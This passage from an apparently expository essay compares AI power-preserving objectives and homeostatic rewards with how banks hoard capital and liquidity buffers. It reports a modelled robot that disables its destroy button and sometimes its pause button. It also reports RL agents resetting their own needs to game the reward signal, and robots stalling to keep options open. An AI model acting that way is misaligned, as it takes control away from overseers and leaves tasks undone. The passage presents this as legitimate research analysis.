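Impact penalties measure what the agent can achieve, while more recent work measures what people can achieve with the agent's help. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power as the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. They developed the idea further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI system, which they call a robot, uses a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. It tries to keep as many goals as possible within their reach, without trying to guess what anyone wants.

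In the 2026 version, a person's capability C(g) is 1 if goal g already holds. Otherwise it is

C(g) = γₕ × expected C(g) in the next state,

and it is zero if the process ends without the goal being reached. C(g) is thus the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. Individual power adds up these capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

A person who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose has one bit of power, and a person with eight such goals has three. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. At ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success give zero bits, one bit less than two certain goals give.

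A second formula combines everyone's power at a given moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

The sum runs over all the people affected, and ξ sets how strongly the robot protects those with the least power. The last step combines power over time. In its simplest form, long-term power is

−log₂ E[Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ)],

where E is the expected value, t counts periods from now, γᵣ is the robot's discount factor and η sets its aversion to periods of low power.

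Using an option lowers this measure. If the robot can do task A or task B but not both, the person has up to one bit while the choice is open. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the person has zero bits after the robot does either task, because nothing remains to choose. The drop is the same whether the task saved a house or tidied a shelf, unless the result changes what the person can do next.

Nevertheless, the robot can't preserve power by refusing forever. C(g) depends on what the robot will do, so if it would never carry out the order, the person's capability is zero from the start. A storehouse that nobody may ever open adds nothing to anyone's power, although its stock would earn the full reward under a flat reserve bonus.

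An AI with this kind of objective is more likely to delay than to refuse. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that must decide how many times a person has to give an order, including confirmations, before it acts. The person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99, and the robot's objective counts only the person's present power. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, and further confirmations lower it. In the 2025 version, which discounts waiting slightly differently, the robot asks for two confirmations.

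These confirmations are useful because they catch mistakes. The 2025 paper adds a second motive for asking. A robot that also values the person's later power will ask more often, because the person then keeps the power to decide for longer. This motive is close to the reserve bonus, which also rewards an agent for every period in which it hasn't yet spent the unit.

The strength of the motive depends on how the model treats the time after the choice. Suppose one person has a single yes-or-no choice, ξ and η are both 1, and discounting is negligible. Each period then adds 0.5 to the sum in the last formula while the choice is open, and 1 once it has gone. A lower total is better for the robot. Over ten periods, the total is 9.5 if the robot acts on the choice in the first period and 5 if it waits until the last, so it has a reason to stall. But if the model ends one period after the robot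 acts, acting at once gives a total of only 1.5. To know whether such a robot would stall in a crisis, a designer therefore has to check where its model of the future ends.

Waiting in an emergency usually destroys options too. Instead of using v and λ, the robot compares the options that spending would save with those it would use up. If a flood would leave someone homeless, spending the emergency fund may preserve far more of their power than it uses up, and the objective then favours spending. But the formulas do not directly include harm that leaves people's options intact, so severe but temporary pain counts only if it stops someone from reaching their goals.

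The protection for people with little power can also stop a robot from spending a reserve. Taking away one person's last yes-or-no choice reduces their power from one bit to zero. Heitzig and Potham prove that if ξ is 1, no increase in the power of one other person who starts with one bit can make up for this loss. If ξ is 3, the same holds for increases in the power of seven such people. A robot with that setting would not use up a reserve that gave one person their last choice, even if doing so would greatly expand the choices of seven others. This may be right if the reserve protects a basic entitlement, but the limit depends on the value of ξ that the designer chose in advance.

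Keeping ever more options does not always increase power in this model, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If b measures how reliably a person picks the best action, the ideal number of options is about

(eᵇ − 1) / (ζ − 1).

At b = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. A flat reserve bonus has no such turning point.

The robot may also treat itself as part of the reserve. In another example, it can disable a button that pauses it and one that destroys it. Under most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to use it too often or considers its help very valuable. A designer who wanted people to be able to sacrifice the robot in an emergency would need to add a rule allowing it.

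Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 objective in a small grid world where a locked door kept a person from reaching other cells. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without learning which cell the person wanted to reach. The objective can therefore lead a robot to use something when doing so creates more options than it removes. But keeping the key had no value in this test, so the robot did not have to choose between using it now and saving it for a later need.

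### Influence that serves no goal

An older measure, called empowerment, does not depend on goals. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could transmit to the future state of the world, so it measures how much influence the person could have. In a fully predictable world, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures the person could bring about.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far this can diverge from the ability to reach goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. A robot can give them either a board of seven switches that do nothing useful or controls that let them reach any of the four goals.

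With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight possibilities per step, or 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits over three steps. With the useful controls, they can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which gives 13 possible futures, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would choose the board, even though the person could reach any one of the four goals with the controls and none with the board.

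The gap can grow without limit as the designer adds switches and time steps. A reserve could have the same fault. A warehouse of assorted spare parts might allow a huge number of arrangements but contain no part that fits the machine that will break down. An agent rewarded for the number of arrangements would guard the warehouse and neglect a small box of the right parts.

The paper also considers goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Goal revelation can stay high even when the person fails to reach the goal. If the wiring of two buttons is swapped, each one reliably produces what the other should, so an observer who knew about the swap could still work out what the person wanted. In the paper's example, goal revelation is 0.9 bits before and after the swap, but the person's chance of success falls from 90% to zero.

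Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high ability to reach goals guarantees a minimum of goal revelation, and that empowerment is always at least as large as goal revelation. However, high empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal revelation, and high goal revelation doesn't guarantee a high ability to reach goals. In 50,000 randomly generated states, divided into groups of 50, the same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in only 57.8% of groups. These random worlds contained no useless switches or swapped buttons, either of which could have lowered agreement further.

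All these comparisons use scores for a single state, so they don't show how an agent should trade influence now against influence later. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures is a safe objective. The lesson for reserves is that an objective should count what people could accomplish with the stock. Even then, the score can fall when people put the stock to good use, because they have less capability left afterward.

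### Rewards for returning to a set level

Homeostatic rewards, the set-level kind modelled on hunger and thirst, give the agent needs that grow over time and pay it for relieving them. If D is the drive, a single number for the total unmet need, the reward at each step is the fall in D:

reward = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

The total telescopes, which means that the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. Only the starting drive minus the final one remains. D can't be negative, so the agent can never earn more in total than the drive it started with. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proves that this limit also holds with discounting. Over n steps, the total is

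D₀ − (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ⁻¹Dₜ − γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ,

where the sum runs from the first step to the one before last. Both subtracted terms are zero or positive, so the total is at most D₀.

The limit applies to gains, and an agent with a full reserve has no gains to make. Suppose the drive is the square of the reserve's shortfall. An agent that starts with a full reserve has D₀ = 0, so the best total it can get is zero, and any spending leaves it worse off until it refills the reserve. The first missing unit lowers its total by 1 point, and the tenth lowers it by 19. Small withdrawals therefore lower the total only slightly, but the agent becomes more reluctant to spend as the crisis deepens.

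If the agent discounts the future, refilling the reserve doesn't fully make up for the loss from spending it. If every missing unit added 6 points to the reservoir manager's drive, the manager would lose a net 2.41 points by releasing one, the same as under the bonus of 0.3 a month. Potential-based shaping cancels this loss with a holding charge, which the homeostatic reward lacks.

### Agents that could reset their own needs

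A limit on the total restricts how much the agent can gain by manipulating the signal. Metoyer tested whether this protects against cheating, using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in two grid-world tasks. In the first, DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned up to one point for success, and less if it took longer.

The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. In half of the comparison, Metoyer gave the agent an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The action made no progress on the task, and using it could never raise the total reward from the needs above 0.75.

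Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In the second task, KeyCorridor, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Agents solved it in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 with it.

The agents did not maximize their reward. Metoyer later checked 200 layouts of each task and found that, at every setting with a reset action, the best plan he examined solved the task, used the reset once or twice, and earned at least 1.46 points. In DoorKey, the agents that could reset their needs earned only about 0.7 points. This was nearly all the reward the needs could give them, but less than half of what they could have earned by also solving the task.

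The agents seem never to have learned the task. Their choices stayed close to random, though the share of steps on which they pressed reset varied from 6% to 27% between settings. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Metoyer had predicted that agents would partly learn to reach the goal and then lose the ability, but he saw this in only 7 of the 77 runs he examined.

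In one DoorKey setting, 1 of 20 runs succeeded with no penalty for resetting, 3 succeeded with a penalty of 0.01 points per reset, and all 20 succeeded with a penalty of 0.1. At 0.1, agents in seven runs still used the reset at least once per episode, and learning was slower than when no reset was available. Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to be too small. He did not test values between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is uncertain how large the penalty must be to work.

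The signal helped as long as agents could not reset it. In the same setting, agents with only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to all 20, and then adding the reset action reduced it to 1. A designer who rewards an agent for a reserve level faces a similar risk if the agent can alter the gauge. The agent could learn to keep the reading high without learning to manage the stock.

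Agents without the reset action sometimes found another way to manipulate the signal. When needs grew quickly, some DoorKey agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. At one of the faster growth rates, this happened in 18 of 20 runs. It didn't help the agents, because the other two needs kept growing. At a still faster rate, agents of this kind had an average discounted return of −0.94. A reserve manager with a similar reward might drain the stock to earn the reward for refilling it. Metoyer found no lasting behaviour like this in KeyCorridor, so it may depend on the task.

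Neither failure was a refusal to spend a reserve, because the agents held no stock that could have reduced the harm from a shock, and no shock came. Metoyer's experiments show that rewarding a level can stop an agent from learning its task even when the best plan would complete it. A direct test of refusal would train two agents in the same environment, reward only one of them for the stock it holds, and then cause a shock in which v exceeds λ. Varying the size of the bonus would show whether the agent that receives it starts to withhold its stock where the inequality predicts.

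## Why banks treat a usable capital buffer as a floor

Banking comes close to such a test. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators required banks to hold a buffer of capital that they could spend in a crisis, but penalised them for spending it. The shock came in 2020 with the Covid-19 pandemic. No group of banks was exempt from the penalties, so researchers have compared banks close to the buffer with banks further above it. Economists have also modelled how large the penalties must be to stop a bank from spending the buffer.

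### A ratio with two lines

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Capital is not a store of cash like the liquid assets that Goodhart wrote about. It is funding that the bank does not have to repay, so it can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators measure it with a ratio,

capital ratio = E / (ω × L),

where E is capital, L is the amount of loans and ω is their average risk weight, which is lower for safer loans.

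A bank with €65 million of capital and €1,000 million of loans at an average risk weight of 50% has a capital ratio of 13%. If €5 million of the loans go bad, the ratio falls to about 12%. It would fall as far if the bank lost nothing and lent another €83 million. A bank can spend capital by absorbing losses or by lending more, and in a crisis regulators want it to keep lending while the losses come in.

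Regulators draw two lines on this scale. The lower line is the minimum, and if a bank falls below it, authorities can take over and restructure the bank or withdraw its licence. The upper line is the minimum plus the buffer. The bank can freely spend any capital above the upper line, which is called headroom.

In the European Union, the buffer has several parts. Every bank must hold a capital conservation buffer worth 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) lists four others: two for banks whose failure would endanger the wider economy, a countercyclical buffer for risks that build up over the economic cycle, and a systemic risk buffer for risks that the rest do not cover.

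All these buffers are usable, because a bank may fall below the upper line and stay in business, but only some are releasable. Suppose the minimum is 10%, the buffer is 2.5 points, and losses take a bank from 12.5% to 11.5%. If the buffer is only usable, the bank is a point below the line and faces the consequences of falling below it. If the authority releases the buffer, the line drops to 10% and the bank is 1.5 points above it. European authorities can lower the countercyclical and systemic risk buffers, while the conservation buffer and the buffers for important banks stay in place.

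### What it costs to enter the buffer

A bank whose capital falls below the top of its buffer faces automatic limits on what it can pay out. According to a joint report by the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board (ECB-ESRB, 2026), the limits cover dividends, staff bonuses and coupons on additional tier 1 bonds, which are debt that counts as capital because it can absorb losses. The limits tighten as the bank's capital approaches the minimum and last until the bank has restored the buffer.

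The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) reports that eight of 13 surveyed jurisdictions tighten the limits on payouts gradually, as Goodhart recommended. The other five are harsher and ban all payouts as soon as a bank enters the buffer. Such a ban has the same all-or-nothing effect as the fixed fine in the reservoir example.

The payout limits exist because banks kept paying shareholders during the 2007–09 crisis while they were losing money and cutting loans. Lloyds TSB, a British bank, paid dividends equal to 167% of its losses in that period. A payout limit keeps capital in a bank that has entered its buffer. It also gives shareholders, managers and bondholders a reason to want the bank to stay out of the buffer, which it can do by lending less.

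A bank that draws on its buffer also faces closer supervision. It has to submit a plan for restoring its capital. If the supervisor disagrees with the plan, it can order the bank to raise more capital by a set date. Banks may also be unsure how long they will have to rebuild the buffer.

The market's reaction is harder to predict. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026), a record of a policy discussion, still describes banks as reluctant to use their buffers because they fear that reaction. In data on 40 banks, the Basel Committee found that each extra percentage point of headroom was associated with a reduction of about 6 basis points (0.06 percentage points) in the cost of five-year insurance against the bank's default. This is consistent with a market penalty for approaching the buffer threshold, but investors would also charge more to insure a weaker bank if there were no threshold.

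Nobody has established which of these costs matters most. The Basel Committee cites a study by Chiarotti and colleagues (2022) of 70 large international banks. Banks with little headroom and a history of stable dividends raised their capital ratios more than their peers after the payout limits came in, which suggests they wanted to protect the dividend. But the committee's own test found no significant difference in market reactions between countries with gradual limits and countries with outright bans.

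### Filling the buffer in normal times

In *A structural model of capital buffer usability* (2026), Lang and Menno combine all these costs into one number and ask how large it must be before banks stop using the buffer. They model a fixed buffer of 2.5 points, since fixed buffers make up most of the requirement in most European countries.

The model has two periods. In the first, each bank decides how much to lend and how much capital to hold. In the second, some loans go bad and the bank pays whatever is left to its shareholders. If losses push its capital ratio below the 10% minimum, authorities close it at a cost of 1% of its loans. A bank may choose a capital ratio below 12.5%, but it then pays a "stigma cost" on every euro it lends. The stigma cost represents the effects of payout limits, the supervisor's attention and the market's suspicion.

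Capital is expensive in the model, because shareholders expect a return of 8% and depositors accept 2%. Even without a buffer rule, banks hold 1 to 2 points more than the minimum to reduce the risk of closure. Filling the whole buffer takes a little more, and a bank does so if

stigma cost > extra funding cost − saving from a lower risk of closure.

Suppose a bank would choose a ratio of 11.2% if left to itself, 1.3 points short of the line. Capital costs 6 points more than deposits, and with an average risk weight of about 50%, each extra point on the ratio requires capital worth half a per cent of loans. The extra funding cost is therefore

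1.3% × 6% × 50% = 0.039%,

or 3.9 basis points. The added capital also lowers the probability of closure by 2 percentage points. Since closure costs 1% of loans, this saves 2 basis points, and the net cost of filling the buffer is 1.9. On €100 million of loans that is €19,000. Any higher stigma cost makes the bank fill the buffer.

Across the cases that Lang and Menno calculate, stigma costs of about 0.5 to 3 basis points are enough to raise capital ratios 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points above their level under a minimum alone. The probability of closure falls by 1.25 to 2 percentage points, and total lending falls by at most 0.13%. In normal times, then, a small penalty makes banks considerably safer with little effect on borrowers.

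### Refusing to spend it in a crisis

Suppose that losses leave a bank with capital equal to 11.5% of the risk-weighted loans it would like to make, and that it cannot sell new shares. It can either make all the loans, enter the buffer and incur the stigma cost, or get back to 12.5% by cutting its loans to 92% (11.5/12.5) of the planned amount.

A bank that cuts lending by 8% gives up the profit on the loans it doesn't make. Only profit above the full cost of a loan counts, including the return that shareholders expect. Competition keeps this extra profit small. If it were 10 basis points per loan, the bank would give up about 0.9 basis points for each euro it still lent. Filling the buffer costs another 1.9 basis points in the earlier example, for a total of 2.8, so a stigma cost of 3 basis points would be enough to make the bank cut lending.

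Lang and Menno find that stigma costs of 0.5 to 3 basis points rule out any outcome in which all banks use their buffers. If every other bank used its buffer, those banks would keep lending and interest rates on loans would stay close to the cost of lending. A single bank could then shrink instead of using its buffer, avoiding the stigma and losing almost no profit.

The range is the same as in normal times because the bank still weighs the stigma cost against the cost of holding a ratio of 12.5%, and the crisis adds only a small loss of profit to the cost of holding it. If a regulator made the stigma weak enough for banks to spend the buffer in a crisis, they would not fill it beforehand. For a fixed buffer, no single level of stigma in this range makes banks willing both to fill the buffer and to use it. The stigma cost would have to fall when the crisis arrives, which is the argument for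 releasable buffers.

The result also shows how a very small penalty can do great harm. The reserve bonus did limited damage at the reservoir because the agent counted all the harm to the town. A bank counts only the margin it loses by refusing a loan, which may be a few basis points even if the firm that needed the loan has to close. A penalty larger than that lost margin is therefore enough to stop the bank from lending, however large v, the full harm the loan would avoid, may be.

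Even if banks will not all use their buffers, it doesn't follow that they will all cut lending. If they all did, loans would become scarce and interest rates would rise. In the model, a one-percentage-point rise in the rate reduces demand for loans by about 8%, so a 10% cut in lending raises the rate by about 1.3 points. One bank might then enter its buffer alone to profit from the higher rate.

By spending its whole buffer, such a bank could lend 25% more than a rival with the same capital (12.5/10 = 1.25). The extra loans would make up a fifth of its lending and earn the additional 1.3 points, a gain of about 26 basis points across all its loans. Lang and Menno's full calculation gives a similar result. A bank that entered the buffer alone would have to face a stigma cost of about 30 basis points for every bank to cut its lending by about 10%. For a 4% cut, a stigma cost of about 10 basis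 points would be enough.

They think such costs are plausible because a bank that enters the buffer alone looks weaker than one that does so alongside other banks. They also cite a review by Andreeva, Bochmann and Couaillier (2020), in which a capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with overall funding costs 2 to 4 basis points higher and bank bond yields 15 to 30 basis points higher.

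The figure for overall funding is the closer match, since the model applies the stigma cost to every loan. At that rate, a bank that spent all 2.5 points of its buffer would pay 5 to 10 basis points more for funding. This is easily enough to rule out general use of the buffer, but only just enough for all banks to cut lending by 4%. Payout limits and supervision would have to supply the rest. If the cost were high enough to rule out general use but too low to keep every bank cutting lending, the model would have no stable outcome in which all banks behave alike. Real banks differ in size and strength, so some might spend their buffers while others cut lending.

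### How banks behave near the line

The capital targets that banks set for themselves suggest that they don't aim for a smaller margin above the buffer, as they would if they regarded it as softer than the minimum. The Basel Committee describes a study of 70 euro area banks by Couaillier (2021), in which targets responded no more strongly to minimum requirements than to buffers. The targets even responded to supervisory guidance, which is not legally binding and triggers no payout limits.

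American banks showed similar caution under an older set of rules. A US bank counts as "well capitalised" if its total capital is at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and below that level it faces restrictions that grow with the shortfall. At the end of 2005, many banks were just above 10%. Four years later, a substantial number had fallen below it, mainly because of losses in the financial crisis.

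Banks do enter their buffers, but usually not by choice. Supervisors in eight of 20 jurisdictions told the Basel Committee that 26 banks had done so since 2017, most of them apparently small and domestic. The typical causes were losses, weak income, operational failures or assets becoming riskier. The median bank used one percentage point of its buffer and took eight and a half months to restore it. Four of the 26 went into resolution, the official procedure for failing banks, and two others were acquired or put up for sale.

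The supervisors reported no damage to lending across the banking system in any of these cases, so the buffers absorbed losses at individual banks. The cases provide less evidence about a general crisis, when the banks that could take over a weak competitor's customers are also under pressure.

### Lending during the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, supervisors told banks to use their buffers if they needed to. In *Caution*, Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2022) tested whether banks near the upper line held back on lending. They started from roughly 30 million loans in the euro area's credit register, which records bank loans to firms above €25,000. They measured how each bank's lending changed between the second half of 2019 and the second half of 2020, and compared the quarter of banks with the least headroom, under 2.6 percentage points, with the rest.

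To separate banks' reluctance to lend from firms' reluctance to borrow, the researchers compared lending to the same firm by different banks. Firms got 3.5% less credit from banks near the line than from their other banks. The gap grew to 9.2% when the researchers compared only banks with similar characteristics.

These figures are differences between banks. Both groups increased their lending during the pandemic, and the banks with little headroom increased theirs by less.

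The banks near the line were also less profitable and had more bad loans, which could have held back their lending anyway. Matching similar banks reduces this problem, but only for differences recorded in the data. Two other checks support the buffer explanation. When the researchers pretended the shock had come in mid-2019, they found no significant gap. When they matched banks with the same capital ratio but different distances to the line, the gap remained. As with the liquid assets that Darst and colleagues studied, the amount above the requirement mattered more than the total.

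Other lenders did not fully make up for the lost credit. Firms that had taken more than a quarter of their credit from banks near the line borrowed about 2.6% less than other firms and cut their workforce by 0.8% more. State guarantees, which were government promises to cover losses on new loans, eliminated the borrowing shortfall for firms that received them but had no significant effect on the difference in jobs.

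*Caution* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, adds that the restraint was stronger at banks that entered the crisis with more undrawn credit lines. When a firm draws on a credit line, the bank's loans grow and its capital ratio falls. These banks therefore had reason to expect their headroom to shrink even if they approved no new loans.

Evidence from the United States is similar. The Basel Committee summarises a 2021 version of a study by Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (published in 2024), which covered 16 large banking groups and about 54,000 firms. Banks with less headroom than the median reduced their lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to their peers, and were 4.6 points more likely to end a lending relationship. For Britain, Lang and Menno list *Useful, usable, and used?*, a Bank of England paper by Mathur,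 Naylor and Rajan (2023), among the studies that found signs that banks would rather cut lending than enter the buffer.

Other results are weaker or contradictory. According to the Basel Committee, Duncan and colleagues (2022) examined a broad set of American banks and found no significant relationship between the banks' buffers at the end of 2019 and their lending in 2020. Schmitz and colleagues (2021), whom Lang and Menno cite as the opposing view, question whether banks face obstacles to using their buffers and whether such obstacles could much affect lending.

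The committee's own analysis of up to 152 banks in 20 jurisdictions linked more headroom to more lending between 2017 and 2021, but the link was no stronger during the pandemic. It was also no longer statistically significant after the committee accounted for differences between banks, a step that removed about a third of the observations. The committee suspects that it missed changes visible in quarterly data because it used half-yearly figures. The European study could also compare loans to the same firm, which the committee could not do with totals for each bank.

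Public support makes the pandemic a limited test for both sides. *Releasing bank buffers to cushion the crisis* (2020) estimates that banks worldwide entered the pandemic with about $5 trillion of capital above the basic requirements for all banks. Governments then paid wages and guaranteed loans, central banks provided cheap funding, and supervisors lowered requirements and restricted dividends. In the Basel Committee's data, the median bank's headroom rose from between 3 and 3.5 percentage points to between 5 and 6.

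Most banks therefore never had to choose between spending the buffer and cutting loans, so the absence of a credit crunch does not show that they would have spent it. Nor does the gap in lending show how they would have responded to large losses without public help. The European results are better evidence that banks try to keep a margin above the level where penalties begin, and that they start conserving capital while they still have that margin.

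### Capital that counts towards two requirements

Some banks could not spend the buffer even if they wanted to. The same euro of capital can count towards several requirements at once, so a bank that spends it to absorb a loss may stay above one minimum but fall below another. ECB-ESRB distinguish these banks from those that are unwilling to spend the buffer because they fear stigma or payout limits.

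The leverage ratio is the simplest example. It compares capital with total assets without weighting them for risk, and the Basel rules set its minimum at 3%. A bank with €1,000 million of assets, whose capital all comes from ordinary shares and retained profits, therefore needs at least €30 million. If its average risk weight is 25%, the risk-weighted minimum of 10% is €25 million and a buffer of 2.5 points adds €6.25 million. A bank holding exactly that €31.25 million can lose only €1.25 million, a fifth of the buffer, before it breaks the leverage rule.

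With an average risk weight of 50%, the risk-weighted minimum alone would be €50 million, and the bank could spend its entire buffer without coming near the leverage limit. The overlap therefore tends to affect banks whose assets have low risk weights.

The Basel Committee estimated how much of the buffer 144 banks could have used in the first half of 2021 without breaking the leverage rule. About 10% of the banks could have used none of it, and about half could have used only part. On average, banks could have used 73% of the buffer. The leverage rule limited use of the buffer most often in Europe, where it affected 74% of banks, compared with 39% in the Americas.

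European banks also have to meet resolution requirements, which make them hold enough capital and long-term debt for authorities to cover their losses and rebuild them if they fail. A bank without enough suitable debt has to fill the gap with capital, which it then cannot spend on losses without falling short of the requirements.

The ECB and ESRB calculate that, under these rules, euro area banks could on average use 45% of the buffer above their ordinary risk-weighted minimum. The estimate covers 83 banking groups at the end of 2024. Banks must also hold a buffer above their risk-weighted resolution requirements, which they may breach earlier. If the calculation uses whichever buffer has the most room above the other minimums, the average rises to 55%.

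The largest international banks could use the smallest share of their buffers. ECB-ESRB draw on Zsámboki, Doležal and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer usability in a complex world*, to partly explain this. These banks issue more of the bonds that count towards the risk-weighted minimum, so they need less shareholders' capital to meet it. Their buffer therefore starts from a lower level of that capital and overlaps more with the other requirements.

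Because of this overlap, a bank with a full 2.5-point buffer may be only half a point from breaking another minimum, and cutting loans may then be its only way to stay within the rules. Couaillier and colleagues list such overlaps among the possible reasons for the behaviour they observed, along with payout limits, market pressure and supervision, but could not separate their effects.

The two problems also need different remedies. Releasing the buffer removes the payout limits and may reduce the stigma, although a bank that expects to have to rebuild the buffer soon may still avoid using the capital. Release does not free capital that another rule requires. If the authority cancelled the whole buffer of the bank with the 25% risk weight, the bank's risk-weighted requirement would fall by €6.25 million, but it could still spend only €1.25 million under the leverage rule.

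## Hoarding of liquid assets, endowments and currency reserves

Regulators let banks' liquidity coverage ratios fall below 100% in a crisis. A bank that spends its capital buffer may come close to a required minimum, but the liquidity ratio has no such minimum below 100%. Banks still keep a margin above 100% and, when it shrinks, lend less to firms and other banks. This protects each bank's own reserve, partly at the expense of banks that are already short of liquidity.

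### A ratio that is all buffer

The formula for the ratio is

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days of stress.

To estimate the outflows, regulators assume that a fixed share of each kind of funding will leave. *The Liquidity Coverage Ratio a decade on* (Doerr and Drehmann, 2026) gives rates of 3% to 10% for retail deposits and 25% to 100% for unsecured funding from companies and financial firms. The bank then subtracts the cash it expects to receive, up to 75% of the outflows.

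Suppose a bank has £60 million of liquid assets and expects no incoming cash. It holds £600 million of household deposits with an outflow rate of 5%, and £20 million of short-term deposits from financial firms with an outflow rate of 100%. Its net outflows are £30 million plus £20 million, so its ratio is £60 million divided by £50 million, or 120%.

If households withdraw £10 million, the bank has £50 million left against expected outflows of £49.5 million, and the ratio drops to 101%. If the financial firms withdraw the £10 million instead, the ratio rises to 125%, because the bank has lost some of its least reliable funding. A bank that wants to protect the ratio therefore has to consider who is withdrawing the money. The Bank of England's *The prudential liquidity framework* (2022) gives withdrawals of stable household deposits and drawings on companies' credit lines as examples of payments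 that lower the ratio sharply.

The standard also becomes more demanding as a crisis goes on. A bank that has already lost 2.5% of its household deposits must still be ready to lose 5% of the remainder, or 7.4% in total. If it meets the standard at 100%, it could survive a larger total loss than a bank that met it at 100% before the crisis.

Regulators meant banks to spend their liquid assets in a crisis, and Saporta calls the whole requirement "one giant buffer". A British bank that falls below its required level has to tell its supervisor and discuss how it will recover. But the lack of a minimum below that level may have made banks more reluctant to spend the assets. Saporta suggests that banks focus on meeting 100% of the requirement partly because they do not know how far below it they may go. Some have suggested setting a clear minimum for times of stress, as capital rules do.

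### Staying well above 100%

Large British banks seem to aim for their own target liquidity ratio, well above the official minimum. The Basel Committee examined their monthly ratios from 2016 to 2022. When a bank's ratio fell below its usual level, the bank tended to raise it the following month, and by more if it had fallen further. When the ratio was above that level, the bank usually let it drift down. Banks whose ratios fluctuated more kept higher averages. No bank fell below 100%, even in 2016 and 2017, when regulators were still phasing in the rule and required less.

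The pattern resembles the buffer-stock saving of households. A bank with unpredictable cash flows has good reason to keep a larger reserve, so the higher averages do not show that banks were protecting the ratio for its own sake. Their refusal to go below 100% when the rules allowed it is more suggestive, although they may have been preparing for the full requirement. British banks also faced no severe and lasting loss of cash in those years, so the data do not show how they would respond to one.

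In the exercise that Saporta described, the Bank of England asked the major British banks in 2019 to plan for a 90-day run on all of them at once, followed by nine months of recovery. According to the Bank of England, the withdrawals added up to about 60% of the banks' initial liquid assets, which would have left them with about 40% if they had no other source of cash.

The banks' combined ratio started at about 140% and was still about 105% at the end of the 90 days. They had to spend heavily at first because withdrawals were so large. Besides cutting lending, they planned to borrow from the central bank and raise interest rates to attract deposits. They would then rebuild their reserves quickly and repay the central bank.

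Some of these plans would have worked less well if every bank had followed them. A bank can attract deposits by paying higher interest, but in a general run many of those deposits would come from other banks that are also losing deposits.

The pandemic was a milder test. According to the Basel Committee, average ratios fell in March 2020 by 4 percentage points at the largest American banks, 5 points in Brazil and 11 points in Mexico, and then recovered. Central banks were lending heavily, and deposits rose at many banks, partly because firms drew on their credit lines and kept the money in their accounts.

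Even so, banks in several countries limited some types of lending or took on new clients more slowly. Some British banks even raised their internal targets for the ratio, which made their reserves harder to use during the crisis. The committee found no evidence of widespread harm from defensive actions, but the pressure on banks was slight and brief.

### How one bank's reserve becomes another's shortage

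Suppose banks A, B and C each expect to lose £100 million in a month of stress. A has lent £30 million to B, B has lent the same amount to C, and C has lent the same amount to firms. All these loans fall due today, and each lender can renew for three months. If they all renew, A has a ratio of 120%, and B and C have 110%.

If A keeps its money instead, A's ratio rises to 150% and B's falls to 80%. B can get back to 110% by refusing to renew its loan to C, which leaves C at 80%. C can then recover only by demanding repayment from the firms. Each bank has acted prudently given what the others had done, but B and C are back where they started, A has an extra £30 million that it may never need, and the firms have lost £30 million of credit.

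A liquidity rule can add to hoarding. Doerr and Drehmann cite work by Ding (2024) showing that when a liquidity ratio constrains banks, those with a surplus become less willing to renew loans to others, and banks that lack liquid assets come under more stress. Banks may also hoard for reasons unrelated to the ratio, such as to protect themselves in case the crisis gets worse or to look strong. Healthy banks may keep cash to buy assets cheaply from rivals forced to sell.

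A bank's reluctance to spend its liquid assets also depends on what it expects other banks to do, as with capital buffers in Lang and Menno's model. No bank wants to be the first to spend, so a bank might refuse even if it believed that all banks would be better off spending together.

The Basel Committee cites two analyses of how much damage banks could do by holding on to liquid assets in a crisis. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that lending to the economy could fall materially if Canada's largest banks all refused to let their liquidity coverage ratios drop below 100% in a severe stress. Coen and colleagues (2019) found that forced sales of assets can cause larger losses if banks are reluctant to let the ratio fall. Both analyses concern hypothetical crises, and Doerr and Drehmann find little empirical work on whether the ratio makes real ones worse.

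### Caution or defence of the number

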